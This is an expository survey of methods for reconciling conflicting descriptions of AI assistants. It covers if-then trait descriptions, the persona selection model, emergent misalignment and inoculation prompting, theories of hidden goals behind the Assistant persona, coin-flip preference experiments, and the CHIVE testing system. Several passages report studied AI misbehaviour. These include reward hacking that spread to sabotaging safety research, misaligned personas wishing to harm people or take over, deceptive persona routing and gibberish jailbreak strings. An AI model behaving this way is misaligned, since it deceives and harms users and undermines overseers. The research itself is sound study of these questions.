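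Their alternative is to describe people with "if-then" statements of the form "if A, then she does X, but if B, then she does Y". Much of the evidence comes from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. To choose the situations, researchers asked children and staff to describe particular campers and noted the conditions they added, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The two features that stood out were whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. The researchers then recorded how campers behaved in five situations: when another child teased or approached them, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.

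The researchers scored each child relative to the average child in the same situation, which removed any tendency that all the children shared. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than the others after a friendly approach from another child. A second child was most aggressive, relative to the others, after friendly approaches. The researchers then compared each child's pattern across two separate sets of occasions. The average correlation would have been about zero if the variation had been noise. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. These correlations are modest, but they show that some of the variation lost in averaging is stable.

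The limited versions of A and B combine into the same kind of if-then statement. If the conversation is about personal advice, the assistant usually defers, and if it is about code, it usually holds firm. Comparing the assistant with others would show how much of this pattern is specific to it. Suppose other assistants defer in 60 per cent of advice disagreements and 30 per cent of coding ones. Ours, at 80 and 20 per cent, is then unusually deferential about advice and unusually firm about code. If the others also deferred at those rates, the if-then statement would still be true and useful for forecasting, but it would describe assistants in general.

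Broad trait words may be a loose way of reporting if-then patterns. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed observations of 63 college students, some of whom saw themselves as consistently conscientious. Those students were no more consistent across situations than the others, but their if-then patterns were much more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, compared with a negligible one for the others. An auditor who writes "it defers to users" may likewise have noticed a real regularity and left out its conditions.

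### Whether conditions can dissolve any conflict

One objection is that this method makes disagreements too easy to explain away. Whenever two descriptions conflict, someone can add a condition that assigns the disputed cases to one or the other. In the extreme, A becomes "it defers in the conversations where it deferred", which is true of any assistant and so can't help predict behavior.

An auditor who adds a condition should show that it improves forecasts for conversations that weren't used to choose it. The split between advice and coding passes this test if new conversations again show rates near 80 per cent for advice and 20 per cent for coding. If both kinds are equally common, knowing which kind a conversation is raises the share of correct guesses from 50 to 80 per cent. A split by whether the user's first message has an even number of words might look just as good in a small sample,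 but it should fail on new conversations.

Fresh cases are necessary because an auditor can try many conditions. Suppose someone tries 20 irrelevant ones, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to matter in the first sample. The probability that at least one appears to matter is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

An irrelevant condition that passes by luck has a 5 per cent chance of passing the same test again on new data. Each added condition also splits the data into smaller groups. Five yes-or-no conditions would sort 400 disagreements into 32 groups averaging 12 or 13 each, too few to estimate most rates well.

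When the researchers in the camp study looked only at the three unpleasant situations (teasing, warnings and punishment), the children's patterns were still stable for verbal aggression and compliance, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.45. The correlation for whining was 0.08, which was not significant. Distinguishing between kinds of unpleasant event therefore helps to describe a child's aggression, but there is little evidence that it helps to describe whining. Mischel and Shoda also warn that categories that matter to the researcher but not to the people being studied will produce unstable patterns.

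A condition is also useful only if a forecaster can check it before seeing the response. "It defers when it is unsure" meets this requirement only if the forecaster can measure the model's uncertainty by something other than whether it defers.

Even a condition that passes can leave open which feature of the context matters. Our assistant might defer on questions about the user's own life, or it might defer on questions without a checkable answer. Both descriptions fit the measured rates if most advice chats are personal and hard to check, and most coding tasks are neither. They differ about a user who insists on the wrong total for a household budget, which is personal but checkable, and about one who insists on a certain style for naming variables, which is neither personal nor checkable. A narrower and more informative conflict has replaced the original one. Ross (2025), a doctoral thesis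 on scientific pluralism, argues that science owes its success to the pursuit of truth and the friction between approaches, not to having many approaches. Auditors who stopped once A and B could both be true would miss the question of which feature matters.

### When two descriptions make the same forecasts

Some pairs of descriptions make all the same predictions and differ only in what they posit. Physicists have argued over such pairs. In *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, Barrett recalls that Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger produced versions of quantum mechanics that accounted equally well for the data but used very different mathematics, and that each found the other's version repulsive. In 1932 John von Neumann showed that the two are, in a sense, equivalent.

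Philosophers still disagree about a similar pair in classical mechanics. The Lagrangian formulation describes an object by its position x and velocity v, and the Hamiltonian formulation uses its position and momentum p. For an object of mass m with potential energy V(x), the central quantities are

L = ½mv² − V(x) and H = p²/2m + V(x)

Here p = mv, so anyone can convert a velocity into a momentum and back. Each formulation has its own rules for deriving motion, and here both give mass times acceleration equal to −dV/dx. Most physicists regard the two as one theory in different notation. Curiel (2011), in *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, disagrees, arguing that their underlying geometrical structures do not match and that classical systems fit the Lagrangian one. North (2019), in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, suggests that the mathematical and metaphysical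 differences may be large enough to make them distinct theories.

Barrett traces much of this dispute to different meanings of "equivalent" and considers three standards. The first requires every model of each theory (a mathematical picture of a way the world could be) to have the same structure as some model of the other. This is too strict, because two versions of general relativity that differ only in a choice of plus and minus signs would not count as equivalent. The second requires each theory's vocabulary to be definable in the other's. Geometry written in terms of points would then not count as equivalent to the same geometry written in terms of lines. Barrett prefers the third, categorical equivalence, which requires a way to translate each theory's models into the other's. Translating a model there and back must return essentially the same model, and the translation must preserve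 the theory's observable content and the relations between its models.

By this standard, the two formulations are equivalent if each is understood in a certain way, but other ways of understanding them are compatible with North's and Curiel's view. Barrett's proof also covers only systems in which the conversion between velocity and momentum is reversible everywhere. Bradley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Mechanics*, extends the proof to gauge theories, in which one starting state allows several mathematical solutions, by first rewriting both formulations to remove the redundancy.

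The coding agent from the discussion of reward shaping raises the same issue. One observer thinks it cares only about the finished program, and another thinks it also values having tests, but both predict the same choices. If the observers use rewards only to rank policies, their descriptions are equivalent. If one means that the network separately represents a value for having tests, and the other denies this, they contradict each other, but only in what they posit inside the network. The shaping formula doesn't show which reading is intended, so the team has to ask the observers what they meant.

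Méloux and colleagues classify Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics as incompatible theories because they posit different entities, even though they make the same predictions. By Barrett's preferred standard, the two can count as equivalent. So if a team reports only that two descriptions of a model make the same predictions, readers can't tell whether the descriptions still disagree.

### Successful models with incompatible posits

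Models can make conflicting assumptions even when each succeeds in its own area, as physicists' models of the atomic nucleus do. Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, describes several, including the liquid drop model, which treats the nucleus as a drop of incompressible fluid and helps explain how fission releases energy. Another, the shell model, arranges protons and neutrons in concentric shells, with special "magic numbers" such as 2, 8 and 20. *Models of the Nucleus* adds that physicists use the liquid drop model for fission and scattering experiments, and the shell model for nuclear decay and experiments that excite a single proton or neutron.

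The models' forecasts for those experiments are complementary by scope, but the models contradict each other about what a nucleus is, since a nucleus doesn't turn from a fluid into a set of shells when the experiment changes. The philosopher Margaret Morrison pressed this point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* reports that there are more than two dozen models of the nucleus, most of them incompatible with one another. Physicists know that the nucleus is a quantum object, so the liquid drop model, which treats it classically, can't be literally true. The shell model does treat it as a quantum object, but doesn't always predict successfully. Similarly, when a description of an AI model forecasts well in one area, that is weak evidence for its posit, and a description with a more accurate posit may still forecast worse in some areas.

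Morrison criticized perspectivism, the view that scientific knowledge always comes from some perspective. Its best-known modern defender, Ronald Giere, compared scientific models to instruments that detect only certain things. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, while a PET scan uses gamma rays to show its activity. Giere concluded that scientific claims are true only relative to a perspective. On this view, the nucleus is a classical drop from one perspective and a quantum system from another. Morrison called this "a re-branded version of instrumentalism", the view that models are tools for prediction, not accounts of what exists.

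The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Morrison's argument assumes the nucleus has definite properties whichever model we use, which Giere would be unlikely to grant. Massimi offers a different defence, that a model can help us explore what might exist even if its parts don't correspond to anything real. This suits an early investigation, when a team wants several candidate motives to test, but is less helpful when the team has to decide which motive an assistant actually has.

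Chakravartty criticises perspectivism from the opposite direction, arguing that we can know facts that don't depend on a perspective. A description can be partial without being relative, since an accurate description of the front of a house is compatible with an accurate description of the back. To deal with models that seem inconsistent, Chakravartty treats most scientific properties as dispositions, or tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. For example, salt dissolves in water unless the water is already saturated. These facts about salt are consistent with each other and don't depend on anyone's point of view.

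The if-then description of our assistant is a fact of this kind. The assistant usually defers about advice and usually holds firm about code, and this is true for both auditors, whichever conversations they read. Chakravartty's approach works less well for the claims that the assistant "has no views of its own" and "has views and stands by them". We could restate them as "it behaves as if it had no views in advice chats" and "it behaves as if it had views in coding tasks", but this removes the contradiction only by dropping the question of whether the assistant has views. Chakravartty accepts that we can know how something behaves without knowing why. However, chemists can also explain salt's behaviour through the forces between molecules, and a similar explanation of the assistant's behaviour would help a team forecast what it will do in a new setting.

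*Models of the Nucleus* defends a position between these two, which keeps more than forecasts but gives up some of the posits. It argues that the liquid drop and shell models contradict each other about things, such as the structure of the nucleus, but are consistent about the processes within it. The experiments support claims about those processes more directly than claims about things. Our two auditors might similarly agree that the assistant weighs its first answer against the user's objection, and that the objection counts for more in advice chats, while disagreeing about whether that first answer should be called a view. They could test the part they agree on by varying how strongly the user objects.

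## Rival accounts of what an AI assistant is

Researchers disagree about what produces the replies of an AI assistant such as Claude. In one account, the replies come from a character that a neural network has learned to simulate. Other accounts add something behind the character, such as a network with its own goals. These accounts lead to similar predictions about everyday conversations, so comparing them mostly means finding where they conflict and whether any experiment helps decide between them.

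### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a network learns in pre-training to simulate the many characters, or "personas", that appear in its data, including real people, fictional characters and robots from science fiction. It also argues that post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with that character.

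The first claim is based on what predicting text requires. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a network has to represent what each of them knows and wants. Developers can turn such a network into a crude assistant by giving it a transcript of a user talking to a helpful assistant and letting it write the assistant's next line. According to the persona selection model, the network still writes the Assistant's lines after post-training, but post-training changes what the Assistant is like.

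Marks and colleagues do not claim to have originated the idea. The pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators in 2022, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed the view the following year. G. and Lindsey explain in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) that a simulator can run any character latent in its training data and has no particular identity of its own.

To forecast the effects of training, the model asks what sort of character would give reply y to prompt x. Rewarding that reply should make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form this is Bayes' rule, where h is a hypothesis about the Assistant's character:

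P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) × P(y | x, h)

Marks and colleagues think the strict form is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it shows how the reasoning works.

### Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting

The model's best-known application is to emergent misalignment, in which training a network to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this when they trained a network to write insecure code and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world.

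Some invented numbers show how Bayes' rule would explain this. Suppose the network gives a 1 per cent probability to a malicious Assistant. A malicious Assistant would slip a security flaw into half of its programs, and a well-meaning one into 1 per cent. A single flawed program then raises the probability of malice to

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

A malicious character would also do harm outside programming, so the misbehaviour spreads.

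The same reasoning explains inoculation prompting, a remedy in which developers rewrite the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour. If the user requests insecure code, both kinds of Assistant will usually supply it, so the insecure code is no evidence of malice and the probability stays at 1 per cent. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on the same code with such prompts do not become broadly misaligned. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a similar case, in which training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research. The sabotage stopped when the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating. Anthropic compares the two kinds of training to a child learning to bully and one learning to play a bully in a school play.

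One critic objected that the persona selection model would have fitted the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so supporters could also have claimed success if the trained model had stayed friendly. A defender replied that many of the flaws in this dataset look deliberate, and estimated that about a sixth of the examples give every user full access to a file when nobody asked for that. The defender added that the relevant measure is the increase in malice over the original model, not how common malice is. The reply is convincing about the direction of the change but doesn't establish its size, because the persona selection model gives no way to work out the probabilities in Bayes' rule. The critic also asked for surprising forecasts made in advance, which is a fair request.

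A study of networks' internal features gives some support to the claim that training draws on characters the network has already learned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined four open models and identified internal features that harmful training strengthens, including some related to deception and sarcasm. Artificially strengthening single features in well-behaved models made up to 62 per cent of their answers misaligned. When the researchers traced these features to a million web documents from a pre-training collection, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

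The resulting character is less coherent than the word "malicious" suggests. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of one open model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. Those trained on insecure code, legal or security data chose the aligned system every time. Yet these three versions gave harmful answers to 65, 92 and 97 per cent of questions when the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each.

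Weckauff and colleagues point out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. It is consistent with both groups, since a malicious character might either boast or lie. But a safety team that knew only that training had selected a malicious persona could not have predicted what the AI would say about itself.

Other researchers question whether selection is the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also erodes the network's ability to tell personas apart. When models trained this way answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often and their answers varied more between repetitions. The two explanations are complementary, since a network could both select a worse character and become worse at simulating characters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026)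 questions whether persona explanations generalise beyond the datasets behind them, and instead examines how similarly the network represents different data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defends a persona account but notes that two existing accounts posit no persona.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) presents a harder case for the model, because its experiments used stories about people and no examples of an assistant misbehaving. It trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories. In 100 of them, a helpful character begins to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained assistant then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. When trained only on harmless stories, it gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of conversations with rude users. In the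 stories for another experiment, helpful characters talked about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The assistant trained on these stories picked up the habit of talking about bees more often than the habit of talking about crows.

The researchers argue that this complicates the persona selection model, because stories about other people are not direct evidence about the Assistant, and a habit of mentioning bees is unlikely to match any character from pre-training. They suggest that the network learns a pattern and repeats it whenever its internal state is close enough to its state during the stories. A supporter of the persona selection model could answer that the network learned something false about helpful people in general from the stories, and that it treats the Assistant as one of them. Both accounts would then predict that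 the Assistant will copy characters who resemble it. But this answer weakens the claim that post-training selects from existing characters, since new stories can give those characters new habits.

### Mistakes that no person would make

Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that is hard to attribute to any human-like character. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. Researchers have used optimisation to find near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests, though a human-like character would have no obvious reason to find these strings persuasive.

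Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's limits. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or not known better. Neither explanation implies the author was doing anything except writing the character. In the arithmetic case, they suspect the network is trying to combine two beliefs about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it answers "no" to simple yes-or-no sums. They think the gibberish exploits faults in the network, much as getting a novelist drunk might change how a character behaves.

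These explanations are plausible, but strange behaviour can't count against the model if supporters can attribute any of it to a poor performance. Marks and colleagues do say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against it. In the novel example, the author might have chosen the number 50 to send readers a coded message.

### What might lie behind the Assistant

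Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. They describe several views of what else might be involved, which differ on whether someone who fully understood the Assistant could still be surprised by the product's behaviour.

| View | What it posits beyond the Assistant | Where behaviour could depart from the Assistant's traits |
|---|---|---|
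| Masked shoggoth | A network with its own goals, which plays the Assistant to serve them | Unfamiliar situations, in which the network may override or drop the character |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which persona to run | Switches of persona that serve whatever post-training rewarded |
| Operating system | No further source of goals, only a simulator, perhaps with minor additions such as a content filter | Simulation errors and filtered content |
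| Faithful actor | A second persona that plays the Assistant as realistically as it can | Nowhere, as long as the actor stays in character |
| Unfaithful actor | A second persona that bends the part to its own ends | Cases in which its aims differ from the Assistant's |
| Narrative | A story in which the Assistant is a character | Points at which the plot calls for a change |

One account compares the network to a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. On this view, the network's goals need not resemble human ones. Another compares it to an unfaithful actor with a human-like psychology, like a man playing Hamlet who makes the prince argue for higher pay for actors. On the narrative view, the Assistant might be sincerely helpful and still turn corrupt without anyone intending it, because the network is continuing the kind of story in which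 that happens.

Marks and colleagues illustrate the router idea with two personas. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob only up to 2020. Developers train the network to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the product deceives the user although neither persona lies. Both solutions give the same answer about the Olympics, but they could differ if the user also asked about an event in 2022, which Bob wouldn't know about.

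### Which of these views conflict

The faithful-actor account differs from the plain-persona account only in positing an actor behind the persona. If the actor never distorts the part, both accounts lead to the same predictions about the Assistant in character. The difference would matter if the actor could stop acting, but then the account would have to include when that happens and what the actor does next.

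Other apparent conflicts arise because the descriptions are about different things. "It only predicts text" is a claim about the network, while "it dislikes harmful requests" is usually a claim about the character. Both can be true, just as a novelist can be calm while writing a furious character. Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant, a character, from the "AI assistant", the whole system that users interact with. They claim that the character's traits largely explain the system's behaviour, so evidence about how the network works counts against their claim only if it shows something else influencing that behaviour.

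The shoggoth and operating-system views do contradict each other, because they disagree about whether the post-trained network has goals of its own. In unfamiliar situations, the product should keep acting like some persona or lapse into ordinary text prediction if the operating-system view is right, but it might pursue a goal that belongs to no persona if the shoggoth view is right. The second forecast is too weak to test, because the shoggoth view doesn't specify the goal or the situations that would reveal it. Calling a model a schemer doesn't solve this problem, since a network with no goals of its own could simulate an Assistant who schemes.

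Marks and colleagues offer one observation against strong versions of the shoggoth view. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, the model continued the text as if it were part of a data file for a programming notebook. They see no more sign of coherent goals in such output than in the output of a network with no post-training. This is modest evidence, because a network that was hiding its goals could produce the same text.

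Marks and colleagues also give reasons to expect the persona to explain much of an assistant's behaviour. Goal-directed behaviour can develop without personas, as it did in networks that started from random settings and learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples. But a language model can already simulate people pursuing goals, and adapting this ability is probably easier than developing a new one. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals. The argument weakens as developers do more post-training, which gives the network more opportunity to learn something new. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming less useful. One critic expects personas to have little influence on any system capable of taking over the world.

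### The coin-flip experiment

Marks and colleagues also looked for the Assistant's preferences in text that the Assistant does not write. They wrote an unfinished user message that assigned one task to heads and another to tails, and stopped just before the user reported the result of a coin flip. The network then had to predict the user's next word. In one example, heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a 7 with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.

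The full experiment used 50 prompts, which paired each of five tasks that Claude prefers with each of five that it avoids, once with heads assigned to the preferred task and once with heads assigned to the other. Claude gave substantially higher probabilities to the preferred outcomes. The pre-trained network that developers turned into Claude typically gave each outcome about 50 per cent.

Supporters of at least three views can explain this. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's. On the narrative view, it has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into the network's simulation of other speakers. The result does count against the strictest operating-system view, on which the network is still a pure predictor after post-training,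 because a pure predictor should treat the coin as fair. Marks and colleagues think it is otherwise weak evidence for one view over another. None of the three implies that there must be a bias, or how large it should be, so each would also have been consistent with a fair coin.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on three families of open models with 400 prompts, varying the order of the tasks as well as the side of the coin. The pre-trained models again stayed close to even odds. In the post-trained models, the bias towards the harmless task generally grew with model size, although one small model, Gemma 3 4B, leaned slightly the other way.

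Nguyen also found links between the bias and the Assistant's character. In checkpoints released from each stage of the OLMo chat model's post-training, the bias appeared when developers began training on pairs of better and worse replies. It never appeared in an OLMo version trained for reasoning, whose pairs compared the quality of reasoning. Training on reckless sports or financial advice also weakened the bias in Qwen 2.5 14B, reducing the probability it gave the harmless outcome from about 81 per cent to about 55. Similar training reduced the probability to about 42 or 43 per cent in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

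These results make it less likely that the preference arose because post-training taught the networks what real users are like. Safety training includes many harmful requests, so it should have made harmful outcomes seem more likely, and the users in the sports and finance data made only ordinary requests. But the results don't show what holds the preference, and Nguyen concludes that it could belong to a character whose influence extends beyond its own lines or to the network as a whole.

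*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that preferences depend on the character a network is playing. In Gemma-3-27B, an internal measure of preference distinguished harmful from benign material. When the network played an evil persona, the measure reversed at the end of the assistant's turn, and the distinction largely disappeared at the end of the user's turn. A network with fixed preferences of its own might not show this reversal, but it would still need to represent the preferences of any character it played, and the measure may have picked those up instead.

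### Whether the Assistant is one character among many

If the Assistant is only one of many personas, the network should have no special relationship to it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in an online debate that Claude "realizes" the Assistant rather than playing it. Lindsey asked in reply what the network is doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript, since it seems odd to say it realizes Kennedy.

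*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* argues that a network playing the Assistant differs from one playing Kennedy because the world responds differently to them. The network playing the Assistant finds the users and programming tools that character would expect, whereas the one playing Kennedy can't phone his wife or sign a cheque, and knows every common programming language, which is hard to reconcile with his biography. The essay therefore predicts that it would be fairly difficult to tell a model that it is Kennedy, train it on many coding tasks, and end up with a system that still takes itself to be a president in the 1960s. The dispute about the word "realize" thus becomes a prediction about the results of training, although the essay reports no such experiment.

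Experiments suggest that post-training sets the Assistant apart from other characters a model can play. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few. Post-trained models had entropy three to four times lower when continuing their own replies than when continuing other text. Their entropy was also lower after their own replies than after other models' answers to the same questions. The pre-trained network that G. and Lindsey tested did not show this difference. The effect persisted when the post-trained models played a pirate or a scientist, but it was strongest for the default Assistant. G. and Lindsey interpret this as a shift from simulating a character towards "enaction", in which the network treats the character's words as its own actions.

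In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B play 22 characters and asked each whether it had written various short texts. For distinctive characters such as the pirate and the dragon, the best predictor of a "yes" was how much less surprising the text was to that character than to the Assistant. G. also tried other personas in place of the Assistant in this comparison, and none predicted the answers as well overall. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model. It is compatible with the claim that the Assistant began as one of many simulated characters, but it counts against the older simulator view that the network has no special identification with any of them.

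## Designing tests on which the descriptions disagree

A discriminating test puts a model in a situation where two descriptions lead to different predictions. In the earlier example of a deferential assistant, one description was that it defers on personal questions, and the other was that it defers on questions without a checkable answer. Their predictions differ when a user insists on the wrong total for a household budget, which is personal but checkable. Suppose the probability of deference in such disputes is 0.9 under the first description and 0.3 under the second. A dispute about whether to repair an old laptop would be less useful, because the question is partly personal and partly checkable, so the two probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.5.

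### Expected information gain

Expected information gain measures how much one response should reduce a team's uncertainty about which description is right. The unit is the bit, and one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. The team starts with a credence w in each description, meaning the probability that it is the right one. It then averages the forecasts p, weighted by credence, to get a mean forecast m. The gain is the average divergence of the forecasts from that mean:

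gain = Σ w × D(p ‖ m), where D(p ‖ m) = p log₂(p/m) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − m))

With equal credences, the mean forecast for the budget dispute is 0.6. The forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3 diverge from that mean by about 0.326 and 0.265 bits, and the gain is the average of the two, about 0.30 bits per response. For the laptop dispute, the mean is 0.55 and the gain is about 0.007 bits, roughly a fortieth as much. If the first description is right, about four budget disputes should be enough on average to favour it by 20 to 1, compared with about 150 laptop disputes.

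The gain depends on where the forecasts lie as well as how far apart they are. Forecasts of 0.45 and 0.55 give 0.007 bits, while the equally distant forecasts of 0.01 and 0.11 give about 0.037. A description that implies "almost never" is therefore relatively easy to test against one that implies "occasionally". The gain also depends on the team's credences. If the team is already 95 per cent confident in the first description, the budget dispute gives only about 0.07 bits.

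The calculation assumes that one of the descriptions is right. Suppose the assistant defers in 18 of 30 budget disputes, a rate of 0.6. This result is about 36 times more probable under the second description than under the first, but both descriptions fit it badly. It is about 70 times more probable under a third option, in which every count from 0 to 30 is equally likely, than under the second description. A team that includes such an option from the start is less likely to mistake the better of two poor descriptions for a good one.

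### Controversial stimuli

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare neural networks as models of human vision. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte gives the example of handwritten digits. People and many networks classify normal digits almost perfectly, so it is hard to tell which network works like the brain. Researchers therefore use AI methods to produce an ambiguous image that one network classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, then show it to people.

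Golan, Kriegeskorte and colleagues called such images controversial stimuli. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) points out that a person's answer must count against at least one of the two networks, since it can't agree with both. It may count against both, for example if the person sees a 5. An adversarial example, which is an input designed to make a network give the wrong answer, may instead fool both networks in the same way and so provide no comparison. Finding a controversial stimulus also doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, because the networks only need to disagree.

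A team can apply the idea to a language model by treating the model as the person in the experiment and the descriptions as the competing networks. The team only needs to find budget disputes for which the forecasts differ, not decide how the assistant ought to handle them. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the descriptions give probabilities, and a single reply doesn't contradict a forecast of 0.9 or one of 0.3. But the team can give the model the same prompt hundreds of times, with no memory of earlier attempts, which isn't possible with people.

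Automating the search is harder for descriptions in plain English. A vision network outputs its own prediction for any image, but a person or another model has to derive a prediction from a description. A program that searches for maximum disagreement may find prompts that confuse this predictor instead of prompts on which the descriptions differ. It may also produce prompts too strange to be informative about ordinary use. *Controversial stimuli* suggests that the second problem isn't inevitable. If two networks differ mainly on ordinary images, a suitable search should produce images that look more like ordinary ones.

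### How CHIVE tests explanations

It is often easier to think of explanations for a model's behaviour than to find ways of choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues took four odd behaviours whose causes other researchers had found with an interpretability tool, and described only the behaviours to two older Claude models. For every behaviour, each model named the reported cause within its first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts.

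Karvonen and colleagues' own system, CHIVE, automates testing such guesses. The earlier example, in which renaming the parameters nearly eliminated Gemma's coding error, came from CHIVE. The system has four steps.

1. **Sample.** CHIVE runs the model under study on thousands of prompts and collects 30 responses to each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
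2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. CHIVE investigates behaviours that score at least 3 and appear in at least 30 per cent of responses. Opus also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, such as whether the response misstates the function's range.
3. **Investigate.** An Opus agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects new responses, and a second model answers the yes-or-no question for every response. The question never changes, so the agent can't redefine the behaviour to suit its explanation. In the more thorough runs, the agent also tries to refute the main alternatives.
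4. **Verify.** A judge model checks whether each edit changed what the agent reported and whether the experiments isolate the supposed cause. It scores the support for the explanation from 1 to 10, and the evaluation data include only investigations that score at least 8.

In one investigation, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and cited the show's fame in its written reasoning. But the show was also first on the list. If fame were the cause, moving the show to the end would make little difference, but if position were the cause, Qwen would pick it much less often. After the move, Qwen picked it in 4 of 30 responses, about as often as if it had chosen two shows at random. An investigation like this costs less than $2 in fees for the Claude models.

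Karvonen and colleagues then turned the experiments into claims that a predictor can judge. Each claim is that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. It counts as true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 points and as false if it moved by 15 or less. The researchers discarded everything in between. This reduces errors due to chance, since the difference between two rates near 50 per cent, each based on 30 responses, has a standard error of about 13 points. It also excludes moderate effects. For example, if an edit eliminates a behaviour that occurred in 30 per cent of responses, the claim is discarded because the rate changed by only 30 points.

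### Joint causes, unstable behaviour and mixed edits

The full set of experiments on Gemma's error shows why one successful edit isn't enough to identify a cause.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| "max" becomes "a", "min" stays | about 17% |
| "min" becomes "offset", "max" stays | about 7% |
| Names become "a" and "b" | 3% |
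| Names become "upper" and "lower" | about 57% |
| Function without the surrounding code | about 93% |
| Added comment on what the parameters do | about 73% |
| Added request to find bugs | about 43% |

An auditor who ran only the second version would blame the word "max", and one who ran only the third would blame "min". Each would see a large effect, but either word alone rarely produces the error. A team would have to test all four combinations to see that the words cause the error together. Conversely, when either of two causes is enough to produce an error, removing them one at a time changes nothing, and the auditor might wrongly rule out both.

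The request to find bugs is harder to interpret. CHIVE's report on the case rejects the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug in order to seem helpful. The error still occurred with the request, but half as often. The 44-point fall lies between the two thresholds, so the rules for claims would have counted this edit as neither true nor false. Reluctance to mention bugs can't be the whole explanation, but it might be part of it. The request may also have made Gemma read the code more carefully.

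Some edits change several things by accident, particularly in long prompts. Karvonen and colleagues had a model compare each pair of prompts without seeing the results and flag edits that altered more than one factor. They also excluded unstable behaviour, such as a story's heroine changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after trivial rewording. They gave another agent a short description of each edit, had it make the edit from scratch, and kept the claim only if the result held. About 90 per cent of claims passed each check.

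A third filter removed vague explanations and made the largest cut. The filters, together with balancing the numbers of true and false claims, reduced the Gemma set from 4,433 claims to 1,294. The more capable models showed fewer behaviours with a concrete cause and so produced fewer usable claims. CHIVE therefore works best on causes that someone can name and edit out of a prompt. A supposed motive such as reward-seeking is harder to remove than a parameter name, so experiments on motives need other designs.

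### Predicting the result without running the test

The surest way to learn an edit's effect is to make the edit, but sometimes no edit changes only the factor in question. For example, no change to a prompt removes a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested and leaves everything else the same. Karvonen and colleagues therefore checked whether tools that read a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, could have predicted CHIVE's results.

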